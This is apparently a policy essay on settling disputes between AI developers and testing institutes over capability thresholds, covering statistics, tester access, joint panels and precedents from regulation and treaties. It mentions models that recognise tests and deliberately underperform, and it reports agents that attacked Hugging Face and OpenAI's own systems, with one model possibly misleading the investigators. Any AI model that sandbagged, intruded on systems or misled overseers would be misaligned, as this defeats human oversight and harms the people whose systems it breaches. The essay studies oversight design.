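UK AISI researches, reviews and approves its experiments and draft reports before it starts work on a new model, and compares this to preregistration in science. Its plan covers tasks, scoring and analysis but not the final prompts, which staff tune once they have access to the model. In a disputed re-test, the two sides should also register the final prompts once they are fixed, and decide how to score refusals, shortcuts, crashed runs and partial solutions. The developer will want only complete solutions to count, but the tester may want partial credit, which UK AISI considers useful for judging how close a model is to a threshold. The tester can record partial credit as a warning without using it in the pass rule.

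The pass rule also has to allow for chance. In the invented example, the threshold is 50 successes on 100 tasks, and the developer scored the model at 41 and the institute at 62. For a true success rate of 50 percent, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5/100), or 5 points, and a one-sided 95 percent margin is 1.645 standard errors, or 8.2 points. This puts the lower line at 41.8 and the upper line at 58.2. The model passes with 41 or fewer successes and counts as past the threshold with 59 or more. A score from 42 to 58 is undetermined.

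A model with a true rate of exactly 50 percent has a 4.4 percent chance of scoring 41 or fewer and the same chance of scoring 59 or more. About nine times in ten, it scores between those limits and its result is undetermined. The developer would rather clear the model at any score below 50, and the institute would rather count any score of 50 or more as a crossing, so both give something up by accepting the guard band.

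The two original scores fall outside the guard band on opposite sides because the band covers only chance, and the two teams' tests differed in other ways. The developer's score of 41 clears the model by the smallest possible amount. The two-sided interval that the teams might use in their joint statement is wider, at 1.96 standard errors, and just includes 50.

More tasks narrow the band:

| Tasks | Clears the model | Undetermined | Past the threshold | Chance of a "past" result if the true rate is 55% | Chance if it is 60% |
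|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 41 or fewer | 42 to 58 | 59 or more | 24% | 62% |
| 400 | 183 or fewer | 184 to 216 | 217 or more | 64% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 473 or fewer | 474 to 526 | 527 or more | 93% | over 99% |

If the first 100 tasks give an undetermined result, the tester can add 300 more from the reserve and apply the line for 400. But checking the result twice raises the probability that a model exactly at the threshold will clear by chance, to as much as about 9 percent, so the rule should use a stricter margin at each check.

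### How many runs the two sides need

Sometimes the two teams need to compare two measured scores rather than one score and a fixed line, for example to find out whether one set-up is really stronger than the other. This takes more runs, because both scores vary by chance. For true rates p₁ and p₂, the number of runs each side needs is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

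The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference. For rates of 45 and 55 percent, n is 7.84 × 0.495 / 0.01, or about 390 runs per side. Detecting a 5-point difference would take about four times as many. By contrast, about 150 tasks give the same 80 percent chance of showing that a model with a true rate of 60 percent exceeds a fixed threshold of 50 percent.

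The formula assumes that the runs are independent. If tasks come in groups of m that share some feature, and results within a group have a correlation of ρ, the number of runs needed is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With groups of five tasks built on the same software and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 1.8, so a test that would need 390 independent runs needs about 700.

The same factor widens the guard band. On 100 such tasks the margin grows from 8.2 points to 11, so a score from 39 to 61 leaves the result undetermined. The developer's score of 41 is no longer low enough to clear the model, and the institute's 62 is barely high enough to put it past the threshold. The developer and the institute should agree on how related the tasks are before the run, because afterwards each will know which answer favors its side.

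Repeated attempts at the same task are also related. Running 39 tasks ten times each gives 390 runs, but with a correlation of 0.5 between attempts at one task, they carry only as much information as single runs of 71 separate tasks. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* repeats each task ten times, works out a success rate for each, and bases its error bars on the number of tasks, not the number of runs. This avoids counting repeats as new evidence, but it still treats the tasks as independent, so the error bars would be too narrow for tasks that share software.

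### Why the highest score should not decide

An institute worried about underestimating a model might propose counting the highest of several honest results. Suppose five teams each test a model with a true rate of 45 percent on 100 new tasks. Their scores will average about 45, but the highest will average about 51, because the top-scoring team has usually had good luck. For a model exactly at the threshold, the chance that at least one of five teams scores 59 or more is 20 percent, compared with 4.4 percent for a single team. Letting a developer choose the lowest of five results would bias the score downward just as much.

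A weak test biases the score in the opposite direction, because poor prompts or stopping too early can only lower it. This bias can be much larger, and adding tasks does not reduce it. With 1,000 tasks per team, the highest of five scores would be less than 2 points too high on average. By contrast, UK AISI found that in late 2024 the best outside software for running models as agents raised their average success on a public programming test by almost 40 percent over a basic set-up.

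Where wrongly continuing would do more damage than a needless hold, the rule should therefore guard mainly against clearing a model that has crossed the threshold. A weak test also produces this error. Choosing the set-up on practice tasks and scoring it once on sealed ones removes most of the upward bias with little extra work. To reduce the downward bias, the rule can disregard a low score unless the tester used the whole elicitation budget.

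The two sides could also lower the clearing line to 38, which would cut the chance of clearing a model exactly at the threshold from 4.4 percent to about 1 percent. The developer would have good reason to object, because a model with a true rate of 41 percent would clear only about 31 percent of the time, down from 54 percent. With 400 tasks, the stricter line would be easier for both sides to accept.

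### Who runs the test, and with what access

Neither side will fully trust a test that the other runs. The institute may suspect the developer's engineers of leaving out their best methods, and the developer may fear leaks or theft. A laboratory that both accept could run the frozen set-up with one observer from each side. The model would stay on the developer's servers, and the laboratory would hold the tasks and score the results. The developer's specialists should still help during practice, since UK AISI considers regular technical discussions with them important for a good evaluation.

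The laboratory's access to the model limits what it can conclude. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels:

| Level | What the tester can do | What a low score supports |
|---|---|---|
| 1, black-box | Send prompts and read the answers and reasoning; use checkpoints and helpful-only versions; switch off filters | Basic assurance, since the tester will probably find only obvious dangers |
| 2, grey-box | Also fine-tune the model on chosen data, change how it picks words and see the probabilities behind them | A more reliable upper estimate of what the model can do |
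| 3, white-box | Also inspect and alter the model's internal calculations and fine-tune it with custom training goals | The most accurate assessment, including a search for abilities that questions alone would miss |

The level matters mainly when the score is low, because a high score in a sound test is strong evidence at any level. Level 2 also requires fewer runs, because a tester who can see the probabilities does not have to estimate all of them by sampling.

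Developers will resist deeper access because it can reveal trade secrets. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that a tester could use word probabilities to work out details of a model's design, and that white-box access might allow theft of the weights. They think developers can reduce these risks by keeping the weights on company servers and giving testers the tools through an interface.

They suggest level 3 for cases such as large jumps in ability where a release decision depends on the result, and a disputed threshold is a similar case. But as of January 2026 they knew of no outside tester that had used white-box access on a closed model, while they considered level 2 "clearly within reach". The EU's Code of Practice requires "appropriate" access without defining it in detail, so an institute can't demand level 3 on the basis of the Code alone. Level 2 is a realistic minimum for a re-test.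 UK AISI often lacks even that because it can't fine-tune the models it tests. It says it may underestimate the most a model can do, partly for this reason and partly because its computing power and custom software are limited.

### Logs and the deadline

The laboratory should keep every prompt, answer, tool command and piece of written reasoning, including those from failed and abandoned runs. Otherwise, a team could restart a disappointing run until it got a better score. The institute will want complete logs to check why the model failed, but the developer will want to limit copies because the model's reasoning may reveal trade secrets and some answers may be dangerous. The laboratory can hold the only full set and let both sides inspect it on site, but it should withhold the sealed tasks from the developer until scoring ends.

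A developer under a hold will want the re-test to finish quickly, while the institute will want more time. Under the EU Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues report that outside testers had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They found that testers with three weeks or less usually cannot design new methods or repeat failed tests. UK AISI needs one to two weeks for automated tests, including checks and reporting, and several weeks for its deepest investigations.

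A re-test can be faster than a first evaluation if the tasks already exist. Within 20 business days, the two sides could spend one week on practice, one on the main run, one on extra tasks if the result is undetermined, and one on challenges and the final report. The order that starts the hold should specify what happens if either side is late. A developer that doesn't provide the agreed access by the deadline should not get a clearance, and an institute that causes a delay should lose the right to renew the hold on the same evidence.

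### What a low score is worth if the model recognised the test

A model that recognises a test may deliberately underperform, and the guard band does not protect against this. A model with a true success rate of 55 percent that deliberately failed a quarter of the tasks it could solve would average about 41 percent and could fall below the threshold. Adding tasks would reduce the uncertainty around that score without correcting it.

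UK AISI's trends report found no evidence that models released up to October 2025 underperformed spontaneously, though they could sometimes do so when testers prompted them to. Apollo's later findings on GPT-5.3-Codex make that reassurance out of date, so a clearance should require both a low score and a log review that finds no unexplained signs of holding back. If such signs remain, the result should be undetermined, even if the score is far below 41. The developer will object that it cannot prove a model tried its best. The registered plan should therefore list the signs that count, so that a vague suspicion cannot block a clearance.

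### The B sample

Under the World Anti-Doping Code, officials divide an athlete's urine between two sealed bottles, A and B, before anyone knows whether there will be a dispute. If a laboratory finds a banned substance in the A sample, the athlete can request an analysis of the B sample and attend its opening or send a representative. If the B sample does not confirm the finding, the authorities normally treat the test as negative.

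A re-test can clear one checkpoint on one threshold without showing that the model is safe. Re-tests in sport have the same limit. In 2006 the American sprinter Marion Jones tested positive for the banned hormone EPO, but her B sample did not confirm it and the authorities dropped the case. This cleared her only of the EPO charge, and the next year she admitted that she had used a steroid several years earlier.

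An athlete's A and B samples contain the same urine, and the same laboratory normally tests them with the same method. Testing the B sample can therefore reveal a handling mistake in the first analysis, but a flaw in the method would probably affect both results. Similarly, re-testing an AI model with the institute's original tasks and prompts would probably repeat any flaws in them.

Anti-doping rules also protect mainly against false accusations. Laboratories do not routinely open the B bottle after a negative A sample. For some substances they also allow a margin in the athlete's favour. The threshold for a cannabis marker in urine is 150 nanograms per millilitre, but laboratories report a positive finding only above 180. An AI procedure that copied these rules would let a developer challenge a positive finding but give the institute no second test after a negative one. Either side should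 be able to request a re-test, because wrongly clearing a model can do more harm than wrongly flagging one.

### The Government Chemist

British food law provides a neutral third test. The Government Chemist has officially refereed disputes over food samples since 1875. Inspectors must take three portions of a sample. The food business gets one, the authorities test another, and the third is kept for the referee. The authorities, the business or a court can send it for analysis. A referral usually costs £250 plus tax, typically about 5 percent of the real cost, and public money covers most of the rest, so a small company can afford to dispute a result.

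In a typical case, the referee's staff analyse the sample three times on each of three days. They also test blank material, which should contain none of the contaminant, and material to which they have added a known amount. A second scientist watches the important steps, and statisticians check the data separately. Both sides receive the same certificate and are asked whether they considered the referee independent. Results can take a couple of weeks or longer.

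An AI laboratory could copy the controls by running two models on the sealed tasks, an older one that both sides agree is below the threshold and another that they agree is above it. If the first scored 65 or the second scored 30, both sides would know the test was faulty before they argued about the disputed model.

In the 2014 to 2017 programme, the referee upheld the public analyst, the official food tester, in 70.2 percent of cases and the food business in 29.2 percent (Walker, 2018, *Referee cases*). The second figure is not an error rate for all official results, because businesses dispute only some results and many of those are close to a legal limit. But it shows that the referee does not simply approve the official result.

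The Government Chemist (2025) described six referrals from 2024:

| Product and dispute | Referee's result |
|---|---|
| Pesticide (acephate) in frozen okra | 0.021 mg/kg, against a limit of 0.01; failed |
| Toxins from mould in basmati rice | 2.30 µg/kg of the main toxin, against a limit of 2.0; failed |
| Formaldehyde from melamine bowls | Below the limit of 15 mg/kg, but failed a separate stability test |
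| Pesticide (propiconazole) in basmati rice | Below the level the laboratory could report; recorded as not detected |
| Pesticide (bifenazate) in passion fruit | No test needed, because the official laboratory found its own calculation error |
| Choking risk and a banned-additive question in jelly sweets | Still under investigation at the time |

The okra result had a margin of error of about 0.008 mg/kg, so even the lower end of its range was above the limit. In disputes over mould toxins in rice, the rules require a result to exceed the limit "beyond reasonable doubt" once the laboratory has allowed for its margin of error. A borderline result therefore favours the business. Food Safety News' *GMOs and mycotoxins on Government Chemist's radar* (2023) reports that a sample of jasmine tea passed a pesticide test because of analytical uncertainty. An AI procedure needs its own rule for borderline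 results. Treating them as undetermined would keep the interim rule in force without deciding for either side.

The passion fruit case ended before the referee did any analysis, so it makes sense to check the original logs and arithmetic before booking a re-test. A dispute over sulphur dioxide in seaweed snacks shows why to check the method too. Walker explained that the dried garlic in the snacks could produce sulphur dioxide during the test. Repeating the same analysis could therefore have repeated the error.

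The Government Chemist's reserve portion can also run out. In one alcohol case, staff did not check for methanol or propanol because they had too little of the sample left (Government Chemist, 2026). A laboratory can copy a frozen checkpoint without limit, but once it has used a sealed task, the developer might have seen it. The institute should therefore set aside enough tasks for the extra 300 runs, and more in case a joint panel wants its own test.

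## Putting the question to a joint panel

A re-test can produce a score inside the guard band, or clear scores that the two sides interpret differently because they disagree about what the threshold means. A joint panel could rule in either case. No American, British or European law provides for such a panel or for the re-test, so the panel's design is still open.

In the invented example, suppose the model succeeds on 40 of 100 tasks in the re-test when it gets one attempt per task, and on 60 when it gets two. Both scores fall outside the guard band of 42 to 58, so the first clears the model and the second puts it past the threshold. Nobody disputes the measurements, but someone has to decide whether "50 percent success" allows a second attempt.

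Anthropic has had a dispute of this sort over its threshold for automated AI research, though with a non-profit, METR, rather than a government institute. The threshold depends partly on whether the overall pace of AI progress has doubled. In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, concluded that the threshold "has already been crossed", in a post quoted in the blogger thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its Responsible Scaling Officer, replied that AI was speeding up the company's research but it was hard to say exactly how much. He promised a separate report on where Anthropic stood against its policy.

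A panel would have to work with an estimate whose range extends well above and below 2. It would also have to decide whether progress on well-specified tasks counts as overall progress, which a narrower estimate would not settle.

### Choosing the members

In commercial arbitration, each side often names one panel member, and those two choose a chair. This gives each side someone on the panel who understands its argument. But if both nominees vote for the side that named them, the chair decides alone. So the two sides should agree in advance on an outside body, such as a national academy of sciences, to appoint the chair if the nominees cannot agree on one within two days.

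The alternative is for the developers and the institute to approve a standing list of experts before any dispute, then draw five at random for each case. This is faster, and the experts can get security clearances in advance. But a random draw reproduces any bias in the list. If 12 of the 20 people on it have worked for an AI developer or taken money from one, the chance that at least three of the five have such ties is about 70 percent. The rules could cap such members at two per panel, with a similar cap on former institute staff.

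### Facts only, or the threshold too

A panel that finds only facts would report that the model scores 40 with one attempt and 60 with two. Both sides already know that, so they would go back to arguing about the threshold. Such a panel is more useful when the sides disagree about whether a task was broken or whether the model was holding back.

A panel that also applies the threshold has to interpret a policy that the developer wrote for itself. The developer may object that outsiders have no authority to say what its policy means, but if it has the last word, it can escape any unwelcome finding by reinterpreting the policy. Courts often read an unclear contract term against the party that drafted it. Under that rule, OpenAI would probably have lost its argument that the "ambiguous" wording of its framework did not require extra safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex. The rule would encourage developers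 to write clearly, but it might also lead them to promise less.

The panel could instead ask which reading best fits the danger the threshold describes. If the text in the invented example concerns attackers who have plenty of time, a second attempt should count and the model has crossed the threshold. If it concerns attackers who would be exposed by a failed attempt, only the first attempt should count. Either way, the panel should use the text as it stood when testing began. The developer can amend the text, but only for later models.

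### Votes, deadlines and deadlock

Suppose a panel of five votes yes or no, and each member has a 70 percent chance of being right, independently of the others. The required majority then matters a great deal:

| Votes needed | Chance that the panel reaches a ruling | Chance that a ruling is right |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 100% | 84% |
| 4 of 5 | 56% | 94% |
| 5 of 5 | 17% | 99% |

Real panel members would read the same logs and make some of the same mistakes, so they would agree more often than independent members would, and their agreement would be weaker evidence. A simple majority still suits a dispute during a hold, because the developer has to keep waiting if the panel fails to rule.

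An odd number of members does not rule out deadlock. A member may withdraw over a conflict of interest. A panel of three could also vote one each for "crossed", "not crossed" and "undetermined". Suppose that in the invented example one of five members withdraws, two of the others would count the second attempt, and two would not. The deadlock rule then decides what happens to the model:

| Deadlock rule | What happens to the model | Who gains from a deadlock |
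|---|---|---|
| Developer's finding stands | It counts as below the threshold and training resumes | Developer |
| Institute's finding stands | It counts as past the threshold and the duties apply | Institute |
| Interim rule continues | Any hold or limits last until they expire | Institute at first, then developer |
| Chair's vote counts twice | It depends on the chair | Neither side can be sure |
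| A higher body takes the case | It has no settled status yet | Whichever side the interim rule favours |

The scores are 40 and 60 in every row. A side that gains from a deadlock needs only two of the four votes, while the other side needs three, so the rule also affects whom each side wants on the panel. Doubling the chair's vote removes that advantage but makes the choice of chair even more important.

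If a panel ends without a ruling, the comparison of harms used for interim holds is a reasonable guide. If wrongly continuing would do 20 times as much harm as a needless hold, a hold is justified once the probability that the model has crossed the threshold exceeds 5 percent. That probability is hard to put below 5 percent when half the members think the model has crossed, so training should stay on hold, or under tight limits, for a further fixed period while a second panel or a higher body takes the case. If the two harms are about equal, limits alone make more sense.

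The panel also needs a deadline, perhaps ten business days after it receives the full file, with one extension of five. The clock should stop while either side withholds material. Members who disagree should write down what evidence would have changed their vote, so both sides know what to test next. Publishing how each member voted would make members more accountable, but some might hesitate to vote against a possible future employer. The panel could publish the reasons and the vote count, and give the names only to the two sides.

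### The FDA's advisory committees

The FDA has consulted outside advisory committees on disputed evidence for decades. It appoints the members, who are mostly doctors and academics, and screens them for financial conflicts, though it can grant waivers. The committees include a consumer representative and usually a nonvoting industry representative.

Before a meeting, the FDA and the drug company each prepare a briefing document, and the agency publishes both. At the meeting, which usually lasts a day, both sides present their evidence and members of the public can speak. The committee then answers the FDA's written questions. Members vote at the same time, so that nobody is influenced by an earlier vote, and then explain their votes aloud. The FDA does not have to follow the result.

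Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (Milbank Quarterly, 2019) found that the FDA departed from its drug committees' advice 22 percent of the time between 2008 and 2015, and that it was stricter than the committee in about three quarters of those cases. Daval and colleagues (JAMA Health Forum, 2023) found that the agency's actions matched 88 percent of votes on approvals from 2010 to 2021. The FDA nearly always approved a drug after a favourable vote but refused approval after only about two thirds of unfavourable ones, which suggests it was more lenient than its committees. The two studies cover different years and kinds of vote, and the number of disagreements also depends on how researchers treat a drug approved years after a first refusal.

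The Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm shows how an agency can get around a vote. In November 2020, ten of eleven committee members voted against treating one favourable trial as the main evidence that the drug worked, and the eleventh was uncertain. The FDA approved it the following June based on its effect on plaques in the brain, but had never asked the committee whether that effect could justify approval. Three members resigned. In an AI dispute, both sides should therefore sign the questions, and the institute should not be able to act on grounds it never put to the panel.

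A drug company can also appeal an FDA decision through formal dispute resolution. The appeal goes up one level of management at a time, and the agency aims to answer within 30 days. The manager considers only the evidence that the original reviewers had, so a company with new data must take it back to them first. A joint panel could copy this rule so that neither side could keep adding tests until the deadline passed. The FDA manager may ask an advisory committee for help, but the agency still makes the decision.

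For medical devices, the FDA has a separate dispute panel, which it rarely uses. In 2001 the panel sided with Lifecore Biomedical in its dispute with the FDA over Intergel, a gel meant to prevent internal scarring after surgery, and the FDA approved the gel. Its seller withdrew it in 2003 after reports of pain and repeat operations. A panel can overrule a cautious regulator and turn out to be wrong, so a ruling that clears a model should lapse if new evidence appears.

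An advisory panel would leave the institute with the final decision, and the developer would gain little beyond a public argument. A binding ruling would be more useful to both sides. They could agree to one in the contract that gives the institute access to the model. American courts limit how far an agency can hand its legal powers to private people, so a binding panel without the developer's consent would probably need a new statute.

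### What outsiders have been able to see

OpenAI gave outsiders unusual access after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research spent six days in OpenAI's offices, the only place they could study the logs. The agreement covered seven questions about what the agents had done and why, including one that OpenAI added. It excluded the strength of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the quality of the company's own investigation.

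The agents compromised more of OpenAI's own systems after the agreed period ended on July 13. Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, thought that later episode was probably more important, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. A panel should therefore decide its own scope after hearing both sides.

OpenAI first planned a two-day visit and supplied about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. It invited the team back twice, and on the third visit it supplied 1,196 transcripts from a simpler, broader search. To check that nothing important was missing, the investigators picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the action that produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95 percent of the relevant messages. A panel could check a developer's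 logs in the same way.

The extra visits gave the team time to revise its account of the incident. Cotra, who was on the team, said its view had changed "in big ways" over the six days, and it learned only on the last day how the agents had organised themselves. A panel that could see the evidence only once, for two days, might have based its ruling on a mistaken account.

The investigators could not run the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted. They also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to read most of the logs. METR found that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and could not rule out that it had deliberately misled the investigators. A panel could instead use another developer's open-weight model, running it on the servers of the developer whose model is in dispute so that the logs stay there. The Decoder's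 *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. A panel ruling on a capability would need a working copy of the frozen checkpoint, but would rarely need the training data unless one side claimed that the test had leaked into it.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, and it allowed only 30 verbatim extracts of the agents' reasoning. METR stated that OpenAI had made no important redactions beyond those the report mentioned. It also acknowledged that worry about discouraging developers from inviting investigators in future had affected some judgement calls in drafting, though it stood by its conclusions. A panel with a contractual or legal right to the evidence would not have to worry about this.

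METR's study of the pace of research at Anthropic went deeper but had the same weakness. Anthropic supplied internal data over about 11 weeks, and METR wrote a report of roughly 100 pages, from which Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR concluded that the company's August risk report understated the acceleration. McCandlish defended the redactions, saying that publishing the exact causes of the speed-up could show others how to go faster. That concern is a fair reason to withhold evidence from the public, but not from a panel bound to secrecy.

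Anthropic has made a separate arrangement that gives METR more freedom to publish. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators to work inside the leading AI companies. On October 15 Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal systems similar to what its own risk teams have, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They can publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions of information such as customer data and some details of model design. Sam Altman also supported giving evaluators employee-like access at OpenAI, but much less is public about how this will work.

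Embedded evaluators could tell a panel whether the logs are complete and whether the model does better at real work than in tests. But they would be poor panel members, because they depend on the company's goodwill for access and may have made one of the disputed findings themselves. Evaluators can already publish their disagreements, though these bind no one. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because Anthropic relied on a staff survey that provided little evidence.

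Classified evidence needs a different arrangement. The US government already has a group that can handle it, the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which CAISI convenes with experts from several agencies. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (May 2026) explains that these experts regularly give feedback on evaluations and that CAISI's agreements with developers allow testing in classified settings. The taskforce could check a secret test for technical errors. But it is a government body with no seat for the developer, and its task is to advise the testers rather than to judge disputes between them and a company.

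British courts sometimes appoint a special advocate, a lawyer with a security clearance who sees secret evidence and argues for the person excluded from it. The advocate generally cannot discuss that evidence with the person afterwards. A panel could appoint a cleared technical expert to do the same for a developer. The expert would still struggle to spot some errors without asking the developer's engineers, so the institute should have to give the engineers a summary of the evidence that is detailed enough for them to answer.

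### Who pays, and whom the testers answer to

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that Trump and six technology companies signed on September 29, calls for independent checks of another kind. Each company is to have internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee the results. On December 3 the White House announced that the companies would hire the auditors by December 31, 2026. The companies are to have minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027, and the board committees aim to hold their first reviews of compliance by the same date, CNA reports.

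The auditors will examine whether a company's controls work, but the accord gives them no power to rule on a disputed threshold. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, the accord also has no rules on who qualifies as independent and no requirement to publish the audits. The commentary notes that an evaluator the company hires and pays differs from one a government appoints. Kumari adds in *US AI accord* that the document sets no single testing method. An audit could still help a panel by showing whether a developer's logs are reliable.

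A tester that declines a fee can still have financial ties to a developer. METR took no payment for the Hugging Face investigation but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. All large developers could instead pay into a common fund each year, in proportion to their spending on computing power. The fund would pay panel members the same fee whatever they decided and buy the computing power they needed.

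The pool of qualified people is also small. During 2026 METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, investigated OpenAI's agents, reviewed Anthropic's risk report and placed staff inside Anthropic. A strict conflict-of-interest rule would exclude METR from almost any panel involving either company, along with many individual experts. Paul Christiano, CAISI's head of AI safety, used to lead alignment research at OpenAI. Full disclosure and the cap of two members with ties are more practical than a ban. Specialists from nuclear or aviation safety could take some of the other seats, since a panel needs people who can judge evidence as well as people who can build tests.

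If government officials decide who can see classified evidence, they can also keep a critic off the panel by refusing or delaying a clearance. The rules should require the standing list to include enough cleared experts before any dispute starts, and let a judge review refusals.

The institute itself may be under political pressure. In April the White House forced out the American centre's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes this partly to the administration's antipathy towards Anthropic. In June officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told the centre to stop publishing its assessments, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

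In October the administration planned to have three of the centre's senior officials report to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. In November two former officials, speaking anonymously, said staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) describes critics' fears that the administration might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry, but gives no example of an altered finding.

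The case for the new arrangement is that it could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. CNA reported that a White House official also told The Information that coordination problems with the Commerce Department showed the need to bring its leaders closer to the people making decisions. This argument has some merit. The centre appears to have tested Anthropic's models days before the June export controls, yet Transformer found that its work had little influence on the decision. It might have had more influence if it had been closer to the White House.

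But influence over a decision is different from independence in making a finding. A developer that has quarrelled with the administration would have good reason to doubt a score that had gone through the White House first. The centre's testers could reduce that doubt by sending their signed finding and raw logs to the panel and to their superiors at the same time. The panel should also be able to question the testers without a White House official in the room.

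## Taking the dispute to an international body

A national panel may end without a ruling, for example if one member withdraws and the others split evenly. The developer and the institute might then want an international body to decide, but no such body has the power to do so today.

### What exists today

The closest candidate for hearing such a dispute is a network of government testing institutes that the United States, Britain, the European Union, Japan and six other members launched in November 2024. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The institutes run joint tests and compare methods. They take part voluntarily, have no common capability threshold and have not agreed to accept one another's findings. China was not a founding member.

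The United Nations General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI in 2025, but the panel summarises research and does not judge individual models. The International Court of Justice settles disputes only between states that accept its jurisdiction, so a developer could not bring a case there.

The United States and China announced a dialogue on AI when Xi Jinping visited the White House in September 2026. According to both governments' announcements, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the dialogue is for exchanging views on risks and benefits. The two governments also agreed to set up a channel for alerting each other to AI incidents.

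Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had somewhat larger hopes for the dialogue, and on November 10 he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared methods could prevent some disputes, but they would give neither country a say over the other's findings.

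Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). In its account of the meeting, China promised more cooperation on AI, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. It is not clear whether the dialogue held the formal session planned for November.

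Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thought a likely trigger for the incident channel would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. He said both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on when to notify each other. A disputed test result would probably not count as an incident, since the model may have harmed nobody, but the two governments could still use the channel to tell each other that a dispute exists.

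China and the United States also disagree about where AI disputes should be settled. China wants the United Nations to have the central role in governing AI, as Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports. Trump has dismissed worldwide regulation as a "globalist scheme", according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

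### What two treaty proposals would change

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Developers that train a model with more than a set amount of computing power would face audits of the model, their information security and their management. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable, powers the current network does not have.

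*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a stricter regime. It is by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, who, like Barnett, work on governance at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Under their draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training and stop dangerous research, with extensive verification because the parties do not trust each other. They acknowledge that the political will for it does not yet exist. In a regime based on the draft, which Barnett summarises, states would prohibit any training run above a fixed amount of computing power, move all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres and check one another's compliance.

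Under that regime, disputes would mainly be about how much computing power a run had used, which inspectors could check against chip records. The run's legality would not depend on the scores of 41 and 62 in the invented example. Under the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, computing power would determine only which models get audits. The institutes would still have to judge the risk, so a developer and its own government's testers could disagree much as they do now.

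A limit on computing power would not prevent capability disputes for long either. Better algorithms would make the limit less effective, so states would have to keep lowering it. One treaty draft that Scholefield and colleagues review would have states meet at least once a year to reconsider the limit, while other researchers recommend a review every couple of months. Between reviews, a capability test could be the only way to tell that permitted models had become dangerous.

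An international body would also need a rule on who has the burden of proof. Scholefield and colleagues contrast two approaches. Righetti assumes that policymakers will have to prove a model dangerous, and recommends tests that would convince them, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a biological weapon with a model's help. Miotti and Wasil would instead require developers to provide affirmative evidence of safety. In the invented example, if the body cannot decide whether the second attempt counts, training continues under Righetti's approach and stops under Miotti and Wasil's.

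### The nuclear precedent

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has long had rules for acting while a dispute continues. Most countries without nuclear weapons have signed safeguards agreements with the agency, which let it check that they are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. These agreements follow INFCIRC/153, a model text from the early 1970s.

Under paragraph 18, the agency's 35-state Board of Governors can decide that it needs a state to do something "essential and urgent" for verification. The state must then act without delay, even if it has begun a formal dispute. An AI treaty could use the same rule to keep a hold in place during an appeal.

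Paragraph 19 applies when the Board finds that the agency cannot verify that a state has not diverted nuclear material, so the Board does not have to prove diversion. It must give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure the Board, and can then report the matter to the UN Security Council. The equivalent in an AI treaty would be a power to act when testers cannot determine whether a model has crossed a capability threshold.

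Under paragraphs 20 and 21, the state can ask for consultations and take part when the Board considers questions the state has raised. Unresolved disputes over the agreement go to three arbitrators under paragraph 22, and their ruling is binding. The state cannot use arbitration to challenge a Board finding under paragraph 19 that the agency cannot verify the state's material, or the Board's action on that finding.

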